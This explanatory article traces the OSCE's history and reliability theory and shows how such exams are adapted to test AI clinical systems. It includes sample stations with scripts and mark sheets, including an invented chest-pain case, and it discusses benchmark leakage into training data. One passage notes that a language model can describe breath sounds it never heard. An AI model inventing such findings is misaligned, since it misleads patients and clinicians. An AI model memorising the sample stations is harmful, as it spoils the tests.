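# Using Clinical Competence Examinations to Evaluate AI in Professional Roles

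## What an OSCE is and why it is being used on AI

An objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) is a practical test of clinical skill. Every candidate completes the same series of short, timed tasks, called stations, many of which involve an actor playing a patient. An examiner watches and marks the performance against a scheme set in advance. Medical schools around the world use OSCEs to examine their students, and licensing bodies use them to help decide who may practise. Since 2024, researchers have also used versions of the exam to compare AI systems with doctors.

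PLAB 2, the British licensing test for doctors who qualified abroad, illustrates the OSCE format. *What is the PLAB 2 exam?*, published by the General Medical Council (GMC), which registers doctors in the UK, lists 16 scenarios of eight minutes each and at least two rest stations, about three hours in all. After a check for electronic aids, candidates enter a circuit of numbered rooms, each starting at a different station. According to the GMC's description of the day, they have 90 seconds to read the instructions on the wall outside each room before going in. A timer sounds after eight minutes, and everyone moves to the next station.

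One station might be a telephone consultation with James Horton, aged 45, the patient in the GMC's *A sample OSCE station*. The candidate plays a junior doctor in general practice and knows only that Mr Horton has rung about a pain in his head. To pass, the candidate has to find out where the pain is, how long it lasts, what sets it off and what other symptoms come with it. The candidate should also ask about medicines, injuries, sleep, diet, drinking and anything that is worrying Mr Horton, then diagnose possible migraine and give suitable advice.

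The GMC's *How will you be tested?* lists three marking headings: data gathering, clinical management and interpersonal skills. An examiner usually stays at one station all day. According to the GMC's *What commitment do we ask for?*, examiners spend an hour calibrating in pairs before the first candidate arrives, to settle doubts about the marking scheme. Every candidate on the circuit therefore meets the same Mr Horton and is marked as consistently as the GMC can manage.

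### The examination it replaced

In the 1960s and early 1970s, medical students took their clinical finals at the bedside, in two parts. In the "long case", a student worked up one patient at length. A series of "short cases" followed, mainly to cover specialties that the long case had missed. This account comes from *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins* (Gleeson, 2026), a memoir by a retired Irish gastroenterologist who helped develop the OSCE, which replaced this format.

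In a long case, one student might draw a talkative patient with an obvious heart murmur, and the next a tired one with little to hear. The two examiners might be lenient or harsh, and they generally did not watch the student take the history, so nobody saw how the student talked to the patient. *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* (Rangiah, 2026), a review written for South African doctors, notes that a candidate's performance with one patient was a poor guide to their performance with another. Even a perfectly fair examiner therefore could not have judged a candidate reliably from a single long case.

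### Barrows and the first simulated patient

Part of the solution already existed in Los Angeles. In 1963 Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, had an artist's model named Rose McWilliams play "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic woman with multiple sclerosis, for his students. He had coached her to simulate paralysed legs, patchy loss of sensation, blindness in one eye and the anxiety of the real patient he had based the part on.

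UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient* traces the idea of using standardized patients to three experiences. As a chief resident in New York, Barrows worked under a physician who watched every student examine a patient from start to finish, because no one else was watching them. Later, when Barrows was running a neurology board examination, a patient told him about "fixing" a hostile, rough candidate by switching an abnormal reflex from one foot to the other. Evidently, patients could fake neurological signs. Finally, McWilliams modeled for a set of teaching films on the neurological examination and learned a good deal of neurology in the process, and it occurred to Barrows that she could learn to play the patient.

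He also gave her a checklist for recording what each student did, and standardized patients still use such checklists. Colleagues were not impressed. One comment was "Hollywood Invades USC Medical School," and deans elsewhere wrote to complain. Barrows answered each school himself and enclosed the article he and Stephen Abrahamson had published in 1964.

Barrows used the term "simulated patient" for someone coached so carefully that a skilled clinician could not tell them from a real patient (quoted in Association of Standardized Patient Educators, 2014). The later term "standardized patient" emphasizes giving every candidate the same case. By 1998, about 95% of US medical schools were teaching with standardized patients. Presenting a case consistently takes training. Bebe McKean, one of the first standardized patients at Southern Illinois University, told Murphy (2016), in *Model Patients,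 Model Medical School*, that she had memorized everything for her debut and then "blurted out everything" to her first student, thinking she was doing well. A student who hears the whole history unprompted has shown no skill in asking for it, and the same fault matters a great deal when software plays the patient.

### Harden, Gleeson and the circuit of stations

The other part of the remedy, the circuit, came from Scotland. In 1975 Ronald Harden and colleagues in Glasgow and Dundee published a preliminary report on what they called a structured examination. Students went round 16 stations on hospital wards, arranged in pairs, and spent five minutes at each. At the first station in a pair, a student performed a task, such as listening to a heart. At the second, the student answered questions about the findings and could not go back to check. In two rotations, 32 students completed the examination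 in a morning.

A doctor unknown to the students could play one patient on the circuit, Elizabeth Henderson, a breathless 23-year-old nurse with asthma. Of the 33 students who answered questions about her afterwards, 32 knew that the attack had begun suddenly a day earlier, but only 11 marked correctly that she smoked 10 to 15 cigarettes a day, and a third missed her name. The old bedside examination would have had trouble revealing these gaps because nobody watched the students take the history.

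Accounts of the OSCE often date it from this 1975 report. Gleeson disputes that, but he has a stake in the question, since he and Harden wrote the 1979 paper that made the name known. His model was the "steeplechase" he sat as a student in Dublin in 1965, in which the whole class moved along a row of microscopes and identified the same slides. He joined Harden in Dundee in 1975 and chose "The Objective Structured Clinical Examination" as the title of his 1977 diploma dissertation. The acronym followed within weeks, because he had to repeat the long phrase in every line of a questionnaire. In June 1977, more than 100 final-year students took the surgical version in one morning, at 20 stations across three wards. The dissertation's title page supports Gleeson on the name, but the 1975 report clearly contained the idea of a timed circuit with checklists.

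Some examiners loathed the OSCE. One complained to Gleeson of "intellectual boredom", and another was glad to be retiring. The format spread anyway, but after the pandemic the United States permanently dropped the clinical skills part of its licensing examination, which had consisted of 12 encounters of 15 minutes each. Gleeson continued to value the long case. He argues that a doctor who meets a new patient has to put together a complete picture, and that short stations do not test this.

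### Miller's pyramid

Medical educators usually place tests on a pyramid that the physician and education researcher George Miller proposed in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990). Its four levels are knows, knows how, shows how, and does. Miller separated them because no single method can capture the whole of medical practice, so each level needs its own method, according to *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016).

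At the bottom of Miller's pyramid, a learner *knows* facts, which a multiple-choice paper can check. At the next level, a learner *knows how* to use them, and can work out from a written history and test results what is wrong or what to do first. Both examples come from *Miller's Pyramid of Assessment*, an NUS Medicine teaching page. The OSCE tests the third level, *shows how*, where the learner performs the task in front of an examiner. The top level, *does*, covers ordinary practice. Norcini's *Work based assessment* (2003) stresses the distinction between this level and the three below it, because only the top level is free of artificial test conditions. Norcini calls the third level "performance" and Rangiah uses that word for the fourth, so Miller's verbs are less ambiguous.

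The route to a UK licence for doctors from abroad tests the lower three levels in order. Before the OSCE, candidates take PLAB 1, which the GMC's *A guide to the PLAB test* describes as a three-hour paper of 180 multiple-choice questions, each with a short scenario and five possible answers. The scenarios make it a test of "knows how" rather than just recall. Adding more questions would not make it a test of the third level, because candidates never have to do anything to or with a patient.

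### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if the candidate would get much the same result again. Suppose Anna beats Ben by ten marks on Monday, and on Thursday the school re-examines the whole class with different patients and examiners. If the class finishes in roughly the same order, Monday's scores were reliable. If Ben now leads and everyone else has changed places, Monday's marks mostly reflected which patients each student happened to get. Measurement specialists express reliability as a number from 0 to 1, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. At 0.8, four fifths of the variation comes from those differences and the rest from the cases, the examiners and the day.

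The other question is what we can conclude from the score. Validity is more useful when tied to a particular conclusion, though textbooks often define it, as Rangiah does, as whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Full marks with James Horton are decent evidence that a candidate can take a headache history by telephone from a cooperative actor. They are weaker evidence that the candidate could do the same with a real caller who plays down the pain, and next to no evidence that the candidate can stitch a wound. Reliability does not guarantee validity. Timing how fast candidates walk between rooms would give highly repeatable results without measuring their medical skill.

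The 1975 trial shows how hard it can be to tell reliability from validity in practice. In a class of 99 students, one group of 33 took the new structured examination and two groups of 33 took the traditional one. Harden's team then compared students' clinical marks with their marks on a written paper. The correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.17 and 0.21 for the traditional groups and 0.63 for the structured group. The higher figure suggests that the structured marks were more reliable, since marks that are mostly luck cannot correlate strongly with anything. It is less clear evidence of validity. Much of the structured score came from multiple-choice questions, so some of the agreement may reflect the shared format. Also, an examination meant to catch what a written paper misses should not agree with that paper too closely.

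Designers also have to trade consistency against realism. A mannequin behaves identically for every candidate but is not much like a patient. An actor with a complicated story is more realistic but, as Rangiah notes, brings more variation into the scores.

### Why evaluators of AI took it up

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, did well on written medical tests early. By 2023, Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 had scored 85% on medical examination questions and OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 86% on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, according to *Evaluating large language models as agents in the clinic* (Mehandru, Miao et al., 2024). Models have improved considerably since then, so these tests leave little room to tell the newer ones apart.

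The larger problem with a multiple-choice exam is that it doesn't test history-taking. Its version of Mr Horton's case would open with something like "a 45-year-old man has recurrent one-sided headaches with nausea", so somebody has already asked the questions and decided which answers mattered. The OSCE candidate starts with a man on the telephone who has a headache, and has to find out the rest by asking. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that, in some settings, doctors reach 60 to 80% of diagnoses from the history alone. Yet at the start of 2024 the paper's team, at Google, could find no rigorous test of whether a language model could take a history.

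In April 2024, Mehandru and colleagues at the University of California's Berkeley and San Francisco campuses proposed the Artificial Intelligence Structured Clinical Examination (AI-SCE) to evaluate "agents", language models that can plan several steps, search records, use tools such as clinical calculators and talk to people. Fixed questions with fixed answers test little of this. The group wanted clinicians, computer scientists and medical researchers to write the cases together, from difficult scenarios or real clinical work.

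Mehandru and colleagues based the test setting on agent-based modelling, a kind of simulation in which researchers observe how many independent actors interact. Developers of self-driving cars already test vehicles against simulated traffic. In the clinical equivalent, language models could play patients and doctors, with behaviour drawn from health records and trial data. Scoring would cover both the final answer and the steps leading to it, such as the model's reasoning and use of tools. Mehandru and colleagues also asked for panels of human evaluators, tests on outside data, monitoring after release, and randomized trials to find out how well the simulations match real clinics.

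The proposed AI-SCE is much broader than an OSCE. An examiner in Dundee could mark only what a student said and did, whereas an AI-SCE would also look at the steps behind an answer. Mehandru and colleagues count that as a gain in interpretability, which holds only if the steps shown are the ones that produced the answer. Their proposal includes no stations, timings or pass mark, and they tested no model. They cite medical schools' move from written tests towards OSCEs as a precedent, but licensing bodies have tended to keep both. For example, South African family doctors and PLAB 2 candidates must pass written papers before they can take their OSCEs.

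### Candidate, patient, examiner

An OSCE has three roles, and software can now fill any of them. The candidate may be a person or an AI system. The patient may be a standardized patient, who is human, or a patient simulator, a language model that plays the case. The examiner may be a clinician or an automated examiner, a language model that scores the transcript or recording against the marking scheme. Seven of the eight possible combinations include AI, so "an AI OSCE" could mean any of those seven.

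The evidence needed depends on which part the AI plays. A medical school that lets students practise on a patient simulator needs to know whether the simulator behaves like a patient. An automated examiner that marks human students needs to give marks that match those of trained clinicians. The score measures the AI's own clinical ability only when the AI is the candidate, and even then the patient or the examiner can distort it. A patient simulator that gives its whole history unprompted, as McKean did on her first day, will make a poor questioner look thorough, and a lenient examiner will raise any candidate's score.

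AI filled different roles in the training and testing of AMIE, Google's language model tuned for diagnostic conversation. In the study that compared it with doctors, AMIE was a candidate, human actors played the patients, and specialist physicians and the actors were the raters. During training, according to Tu and colleagues, AMIE wrote the cases and played the doctor, the patient, the moderator who decided when a conversation was over, and the critic who commented on the doctor's performance.

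## Building a station for an AI candidate

An examination case takes more care to write than the practice cases AMIE generated for itself, because the case writers must decide beforehand what a good candidate would find out and what would count as failure. Medical schools have a routine for this, and most of it still works when the candidate is software, though nearly every step needs some change. A video consultation for chest pain is one example.

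### The blueprint

Examiners plan the whole examination before writing individual stations. They draw up a blueprint, a grid with skills such as history taking along one side and medical problems along the other, and then write stations to fill the cells. *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (Khan, Gaunt and colleagues, 2013), a guide for medical schools, gives an example with ten questions, three on procedures, four on physical examination and three on history taking. The questions cover acute medicine, ear, nose and throat problems, children and older patients. Without a grid, a committee of cardiologists could easily write too many stations on heart problems. Examiners also have to set the number of stations at this point, since reliability depends heavily on it.

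An examination for an AI candidate has to leave some areas untested. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, tested a version of AMIE that speaks with patients over a video link. Their 100 scenarios covered the heart and lungs, the abdomen, the head and neck, neurology and psychiatry, and muscles and joints. They left out children, skin disease, obstetrics, intimate examinations, hospital inpatients and routine check-ups, partly because an actor cannot produce a rash. A high score is therefore not evidence that the system can assess rashes, which patients may well want to show to a system with a camera.

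Cases in which the patient should stay at home matter more than usual, because only they would expose a system that sent everybody to hospital. Such a system would do very well at a chest-pain station. In each area, Nagda and colleagues included two cases in which the complaint had already cleared up. Misleading patients are also useful, such as one who names one medicine while holding up a bottle of another. Nagda and colleagues suggest that video may help most in cases like this, but their automated tests included few adversarial examples.

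The blueprint should also include requests that the system cannot meet. For example, a patient might ask the candidate to listen to his chest through the laptop. Nagda and colleagues expect a system to admit that it can't and to send him to someone who can. A doctor would be unlikely to report breath sounds after a video call, but a language model can write a fluent description of sounds it never heard.

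### Fixing the candidate

Station templates have a line for the candidate's level, such as "final-year student". For an AI, this line has to name the exact model version, its prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the conversation), its tools, such as a search engine or drug database, and any software that connects several models. A system counts as a different candidate if its developer changes any of these.

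AMIE's video system has three parts, all running on Google's Gemini models. One talks to the patient, one plans the consultation, and one keeps a record of what it sees and hears. Nagda and colleagues ran 20 simulated consultations with an automated examiner, in which the full system earned 87% of the marks and the talking part alone earned 71%. Both setups use Gemini, so naming only the model would not show which one was tested.

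An AI candidate's configuration can change partway through a station. After each conversation with an actor, AMIE filled in a questionnaire on diagnosis and treatment by writing several drafts and combining them, which it had no time to do during the conversation. The diagnosis marks therefore come from a slower and probably better configuration than the one that talked to the patient. Doctors also filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair, but a report of the results should state both configurations.

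One large advantage of testing software is that examiners can repeat a station without the candidate remembering it, as a student would, provided the model's memory features are switched off. They can therefore estimate how often it makes a dangerous mistake, but this takes many runs. A system that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure, so 20 clean runs can't rule out a rate that high with more than about 95% confidence. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 clean runs, or 50 hours of acting if each run lasts ten minutes. The examiners also need to decide in advance whether to count the first run, the average or the worst. Repeating one station doesn't show how the model would perform on another.

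### Instructions and script

Khan and colleagues' template sets out who and where candidates are, what has already happened, and what they should and need not do. For a patient called Alan Reid, aged 58, the instructions might state that the candidate is a doctor on a video consultation service, that Mr Reid has booked a call about indigestion, and that his records are unavailable. The candidate would have ten minutes to find out what is wrong and tell him what to do.

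The instructions say "indigestion" because that is Mr Reid's own word, and "chest pain" would give away part of the answer. An AI receives these instructions as part of its prompt, so a developer who adds a reminder to think about heart attacks is coaching the candidate. Doctors and software should get the same wording. The software may also need a few facts that a doctor would know from being in the room, such as whether the camera is working and whether the candidate can call an ambulance itself.

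The patient's script is longer. Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues, in *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)*, published in 2017, list what it should contain: the patient's situation and history, mood and manner, the signs to simulate, and cues. Nagda and colleagues print a full example. Maria Lopez, 38, opens with a dull ache in her upper stomach and reveals only on questioning that she has taken ibuprofen almost daily for two weeks, the likely cause. She is also worried about cancer. Mr Reid's script could follow the same pattern:

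| When | What Mr Reid says or does |
|---|---|
| Opening line, for every candidate | "I've had terrible indigestion since breakfast. My wife made me ring." |
| If asked about the pain | It is a heavy, tight feeling behind the breastbone. It began two hours ago as he carried boxes upstairs and has not gone away. Antacids did nothing. |
| If asked whether it spreads | His left arm aches. |
| If asked about other symptoms | He feels sick and short of breath. |
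| If asked about his health or family | He has type 2 diabetes and smokes 20 cigarettes a day. His father died of a heart attack at 56. |
| Only after the candidate explains why every medicine matters, or assures him of privacy | He took sildenafil (Viagra) last night. |
| If told to go to hospital | "Can't it wait until tomorrow?" He agrees once the candidate gives him a reason. |
| Throughout | He keeps a fist against his chest, pauses for breath in long sentences and wipes his forehead. |

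The sildenafil matters because ambulance crews often treat chest pain with nitrates, and the two drugs together can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Mr Reid is embarrassed about taking it and doesn't mention it until he trusts the candidate. The script ties the disclosure to something the candidate says, because if actors were told only to disclose it "when you trust the doctor", one might warm to a candidate in a minute and another never.

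In a typed consultation, a language model can send a dozen questions in one message and collect most of the table in a single reply. To prevent this, the actor might answer only the first two questions in any message, whether a model or a doctor sent it.

### Props and findings

In an ordinary OSCE, the candidate can put a stethoscope on the patient. Khan and colleagues point out that a station on detecting a heart murmur needs a real patient who has one. Over video, the candidate cannot use a stethoscope, tap the chest or press deep into the abdomen. Some visible signs may not show clearly either. Nagda and colleagues sorted signs by how well an ordinary video call can show them. They rated chest pain with obvious distress as highly feasible, but warned that the visibility of pallor and sweating depends on lighting and skin tone. Mr Reid therefore wipes his forehead, which a camera will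 pick up.

In a typed consultation, an actor playing a patient would have to write that he is clutching his chest, leaving the candidate nothing to notice. Patients simulated by software raise the same difficulty. In Nagda and colleagues' automated consultations, AMIE received the patient's gestures as written captions, such as a note that she was pressing on her abdomen and wincing. These captions test whether a system can interpret a gesture but not whether it would have seen it.

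Examiners in a hospital OSCE often hand over test results when a candidate asks for them. A remote station has to deliver them another way, such as through a message on the screen or an object in the patient's house. Four minutes into the call, Mr Reid holds up his smartwatch to show a heart tracing labelled "normal" and asks whether that means his heart is fine. The tracing cannot rule out a heart attack, because a watch records the heart from a single angle. The tracing is a misleading finding, since a candidate can read the screen correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

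### The clock and the mark sheet

Khan and colleagues give five to ten minutes as the usual length of a station. Zafar, Aboueisha and colleagues (2026), in *Ten tips for utilizing AI to generate high quality OSCE stations*, suggest seven to ten minutes for undergraduates and 12 to 15 for postgraduates. The time limit forces a human candidate to choose which questions to ask. A chatbot that types a paragraph in a second is under no such pressure, and how much fits into a typed consultation depends mostly on how fast the patient reads and types. Limiting the number of messages, or the words in each, would come closer to the original purpose.

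Time matters again in a spoken consultation, though it is partly a test of the engineering. An earlier design for a video system took 21.4 seconds on average to respond, according to Nagda and colleagues. At that speed, 20 replies would leave Mr Reid waiting in silence for about seven of his ten minutes. Their own system took 2.6 seconds. For Mr Reid, it is more useful to measure how long the candidate takes to tell him to call an ambulance. The examiner should note the minute, because giving the right advice only after forty excellent questions would be a poor performance.

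Nagda and colleagues gave each scenario a 20-point case-specific rubric, with half points for partial success. Maria Lopez's case has six points for history, four for observation and examination, four for diagnosis, four for treatment, and two for communication. A candidate who fails to rule out ulcer, bleeding and cancer loses two points, and so could still score 90%.

Mr Reid's mark sheet is shorter and stricter. The checklist has five items, worth one point each:

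1. Establishes that the pain came on with effort and has not stopped.
2. Asks whether the pain spreads.
3. Asks about at least two of diabetes, smoking and heart disease in the family.
4. Remarks on his breathing or the fist against his chest before he mentions either.
5. Tells him to let the ambulance crew know about the sildenafil.

The examiner also gives one global rating, from 1 to 5, for how well the candidate handled the call as an emergency. A 1 means the candidate treated it as routine. A 3 means Mr Reid got the right advice, but late or without a convincing reason. A 5 means the candidate recognised the danger early, explained it plainly and stayed on the line until Mr Reid agreed to call.

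A candidate fails the station, whatever its other marks, if it ends the consultation without telling Mr Reid to call an ambulance now. Without this rule, a candidate could earn the first four points, book him an appointment for the next day and still score 80%. The rule needs careful wording for language models, which often close with general advice to seek help if symptoms get worse. Mr Reid's symptoms are already bad enough to need an ambulance, so a candidate that tells him to "call an ambulance if it gets worse" also fails.

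### Rehearsal

Colleagues should review a new station, and then a few candidates should try it out. Khan and colleagues suggest testing it in a mock examination or including it as an unmarked station in a real one. They advise telling candidates that the circuit includes a pilot station without saying which it is. Lewis and colleagues recommend fixing every problem found in a dry run before using the case.

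A pilot for an AI station should include a deliberately weak system as well as a strong one, to show whether the marks separate them. The pilot also lets the developers see the station. Nagda and colleagues piloted their examination on 20 scenarios, with AMIE and doctors each consulting by text, audio and video, and then used 100 different scenarios for the main study. Reusing the pilot cases would have meant testing AMIE on material they had already used to check it.

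The actors need rehearsal too. Khan and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 15 hours to train one simulated patient, and recommend having independent trainers check performances on video. They also advise booking reserves, because actors tire. With an AI candidate, actors must learn to sit through odd silences and long speeches without helping. Nagda and colleagues cite research in which people who believed they were talking to a chatbot described their symptoms less well. Actors may do the same when they hear a synthetic voice, so rehearsals should include both human and AI candidates, and trainers should compare the recordings.

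### Secrecy and replacement

Medical schools closely guard the content of their stations. Khan and colleagues describe keeping morning candidates in a separate room, without phones, until all the afternoon candidates have arrived. Staff collect the papers before examiners leave. Zafar and colleagues add encrypted storage, a log of who has opened each case, and a ban on using public AI tools for final examination material.

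These precautions are meant for people, who might tell a few friends. If Mr Reid's script and mark sheet reach a public website, a developer may collect them with other web data and train a model on them. Every copy of the model could then ask about the sildenafil because it appeared in the training data, so a good score would no longer show that the model could take a history. Isolating the model before the exam would not remove this information.

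Nagda and colleagues published Maria Lopez's case in full, including the diagnosis and rubric. This is good scientific practice, but it probably spoils the case as a test for later models. Testing also leaks information. If a developer hosts the candidate on its own computers, everything Mr Reid says passes through them. If the developer's model also plays Mr Reid, his whole script passes through them too. Examiners who want to reuse a station need an agreement that the developer will neither keep the conversations nor train on them.

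Stations therefore need regular replacement. Zafar and colleagues recommend writing three to five variants of each validated case and rotating them, while keeping the main diagnosis and essential checklist items constant. Their chest pain example shows how hard it is to keep variants equivalent. One patient is a 58-year-old diabetic smoker with a classic heart attack, another is a 45-year-old woman whose pain might be a panic attack, and the third, an unusual case, is a 52-year-old who recently gave birth and might have a blood clot in the lung. Candidates who get different variants are not taking quite the same test.

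Small changes to the patient's age and setting may not expose memorization in an AI, since a model that has memorized "indigestion, boxes, ambulance" would still give the right advice. A better variant would keep Mr Reid's opening line but change the correct answer. The burning would follow a late curry, come on when he lies down and go away with antacids, and he would have none of the other symptoms. A model that still advises calling an ambulance might be overcautious or might be repeating a memorized answer, and a third version would help to tell which. Examiners can also compare a model's marks on old stations with its marks on fresh ones of similar difficulty. Much lower marks on the fresh stations would suggest that the old ones had leaked.

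### Stations written by language models

Replacing stations is slow, so examiners have reason to use a language model to help. Szychowiak, Wong-So and colleagues (2026), a French team, report a small comparison in *Large language model-generated versus teacher-written objective structured clinical examination stations*. A teacher wrote five stations, and OpenAI's GPT-4o generated five with the same learning objectives, including one on acute coronary syndrome, the family of conditions that Mr Reid probably has. Seven medical academics assessed all ten without knowing who had written which. A station counted as ready to use if at least four of the seven judged it good enough for students.

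All five of the teacher's stations passed, but only one of GPT-4o's did. For acute coronary syndrome, six of the seven assessors approved the teacher's station and two approved GPT-4o's. The assessors mostly objected to inaccuracies and to marking grids that did not match the learning objectives. GPT-4o wrote believable laboratory results, but its ECGs were wrong, and its chest X-ray had an extra rib and did not show the intended pneumonia. The team replaced the ECGs with real ones before the assessment but left the X-ray unchanged.

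The one successful station was supposed to involve a patient, but GPT-4o wrote it with a health professional instead three times in a row. The team used the result anyway, and five assessors approved it, compared with four for the teacher's version, which some found too hard. The other four stations did not go through repeated attempts, which may have given this one an advantage.

Writing a station with GPT-4o took a median of 24 minutes, including formatting and proofreading, compared with 54 minutes for the teacher. The median saving within pairs was 29 minutes, though with five pairs this could be chance (P = 0.06). Developing the prompt had taken 24 hours, so the team would need to write about 50 stations to recover that time, not counting any corrections. The same teacher wrote the prompt and the human stations, and the seven assessors agreed only moderately with one another.

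A second French study looks much more encouraging at first. Zouakia, Logak and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Objective Structured Clinical Examination Generation in Digital Health Education*, had GPT-4o write 24 stations on subjects such as cybersecurity and telehealth, using three set-ups. The best set-up used a long prompt that divided the work into steps, with separate roles for writing the candidate's instructions, the checklist and the patient's script. Two experts each rated its eight stations, and they judged the station usable without major revisions in 14 of the 16 ratings. They did so in nine of 16 for each of the simpler set-ups.

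Much of the gap between the studies comes from their different standards. Szychowiak and colleagues asked whether students could use a station as it stood, and only five of the 16 ratings in Zouakia and colleagues' best set-up met that standard. The stations in both studies also had similar weaknesses. Only one of those eight checklists had properly distinct items, and only three had clear criteria for awarding each mark. The candidate's instructions often hinted at the answers. In one station, the instructions mentioned a message the patient had received on a secure platform, but her script said she owned neither a smartphone nor a computer.

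Both studies used GPT-4o, which much newer models have overtaken, so their failure rates are a poor guide to what a current model would write. Reviewers can still check new stations for the same errors. Szychowiak and colleagues suggest that experts write the marking grid first and let the model write the scenario around it. For a station like Mr Reid's, doctors would then decide what counts as a fatal error. This matters even more if the model writing the station is related to the candidate, because it may well leave sildenafil out of the station if it tends to overlook the drug when answering.

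## How many stations a dependable score needs

Good stations take a long time to write and leak easily, so examiners would like to use as few as possible. The minimum depends mostly on how much a candidate's performance varies from one patient to the next, the same problem that undermined the old long case.

### Case specificity

A doctor who sends Alan Reid to hospital within two minutes might still miss the migraine in James Horton, the GMC's headache patient. Measurement researchers call this case specificity. Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory*, credit the idea to *Medical Problem Solving*, a 1978 book by Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka. Elstein and colleagues found that success on one problem was a poor predictor of success on another, which suggests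 that good diagnosticians don't have a general problem-solving skill that one long case could reveal. One likely reason is that candidates know more about some conditions than others, or have seen more of them.

The finding has held up in different settings. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* traces it from computer simulations for medical students in the 1980s to examinations with standardized patients in 2004. The paper also reports it in practising anesthesiologists handling realistic simulated emergencies, so years of experience do not remove it. According to *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a Dutch study, the correlation between scores on different cases rarely exceeds 0.1 to 0.3, and examiner disagreement is a small source of error by comparison. At a correlation of 0.2, a candidate's mark with Mr Reid accounts for only 4% of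 the variation in marks with Mr Horton.

This is why the number of cases matters more than the length of each. Another ten minutes with Mr Reid would show the examiner more about how the candidate handles a possible heart attack but nothing about headaches, while ten minutes with a new patient would test different knowledge.

Examiners can spread a test over too many cases, since candidates need time to get to know each patient. *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to a type of written test of clinical reasoning, warns that a single question per case makes the test too demanding and recommends about three. Tests with 20 cases and 60 questions reach reliabilities above 0.75 in an hour.

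### Generalizability theory

To work out how many cases are enough, examiners use generalizability theory, a statistical method that divides the variation in scores among its sources. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the method, the aim is to estimate how far a score would carry over to other conditions the examiner would have accepted just as readily. For an OSCE, those conditions are mainly other cases.

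The simplest useful version has three parts:

- P is the variance between candidates, meaning differences in how well they would do on average over all the cases the examiners might have chosen.
- C is the candidate-by-case variance. Anna beats Ben on chest pain and Ben beats Anna on headaches, so their order depends on the case.
- E is the remaining noise, which would change if the same candidate met the same case again.

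With n stations and r runs of each station, the formula is:

**reliability = P / (P + C/n + E/(n × r))**

Averaging over n stations shrinks C to C/n, because the cases that suit a candidate offset those that don't. Running every station r times gives n × r performances, so the noise shrinks to E/(n × r). P does not shrink, because the candidate is the same throughout. In general, the examiner divides each interaction by the number of conditions averaged over. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) sets out this rule for a more complicated design.

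Suppose that P = 0.20, C = 0.60 and E = 0.20. These figures are invented, but they imply a correlation of 0.20 between any two cases, which is in the middle of the range found for people.

| Stations | Runs of each | Performances | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.075 + 0.025) | 0.67 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.075 + 0.005) | 0.71 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.015 + 0.005) | 0.91 |

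The last two rows need the same amount of testing, but only using forty different stations raises reliability much. Even unlimited reruns would raise the eight-station examination's reliability only to 0.73. With one run of each station, a reliability of 0.80 would take 16 stations and 0.90 would take 36.

Averaging repeated runs, though easy to do with software, does not remove a model's consistent errors. A model that misses the sildenafil because it tends to overlook that drug will probably miss it on most runs. The tutorial makes the same point about language models used as raters, whose quirks with a particular prompt persist across runs.

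The formula leaves out how hard the cases are, because difficulty doesn't affect the ranking when every candidate meets the same cases. Difficulty does matter when candidates meet different cases or have to reach a fixed mark, because easy cases then raise a candidate's score. Measurement specialists therefore distinguish relative error, which affects only the ranking, from absolute error, which also includes difficulty. *Assessment architecture, scoring, and evidence of quality in objective structured clinical examinations* (Espada-Salgado, Ramirez-Mora and colleagues, 2026), a review of dental examinations, cites a study that needed about 12 stations to rank candidates and 17 for pass/fail decisions. An evaluator who gives one AI system the original chest-pain station and another a rotated variant also has to account for difficulty, and so needs more stations for the same confidence.

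### Reliability in examinations of people

Published OSCEs have often been too short. Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores*, combined 188 values of Cronbach's alpha from 39 studies. Alpha estimates reliability from how consistently the parts of a test rank the candidates. The pooled value was 0.66 across stations (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.70) and 0.78 across the items within a station (0.73 to 0.82). Case specificity would produce such a difference, because all the items at one station concern the same patient. A school that calculated alpha from a single station's checklist would therefore overestimate the exam's reliability.

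A later master's thesis, *Reliability & Validity of the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (Al Ghaithi, 2016), covered 49 studies and found a similar mean reliability of 0.70, with wide variation between studies. Specialists usually want at least 0.90 for certification and 0.80 to 0.89 for a medical school's final examinations. By the formula, an examination with a reliability of 0.66 would need about twice as many stations to reach 0.80, and between four and five times as many to reach 0.90.

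Brannick and colleagues also found that communication scores were less reliable than clinical scores across stations but more reliable within a station. Plausibly, an examiner forms one impression of a candidate's manner and marks every communication item accordingly, so the items agree. But a candidate who calms an anxious mother may handle an angry son badly at the next station. A high empathy rating for an AI system over a handful of cases is therefore weaker evidence than the agreement between items suggests.

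In their meta-analysis, Brannick and colleagues found that OSCEs with more stations and more examiners per station tended to be more reliable, but some OSCEs were more reliable than others for reasons the researchers could not identify. Individual studies also need careful reading.

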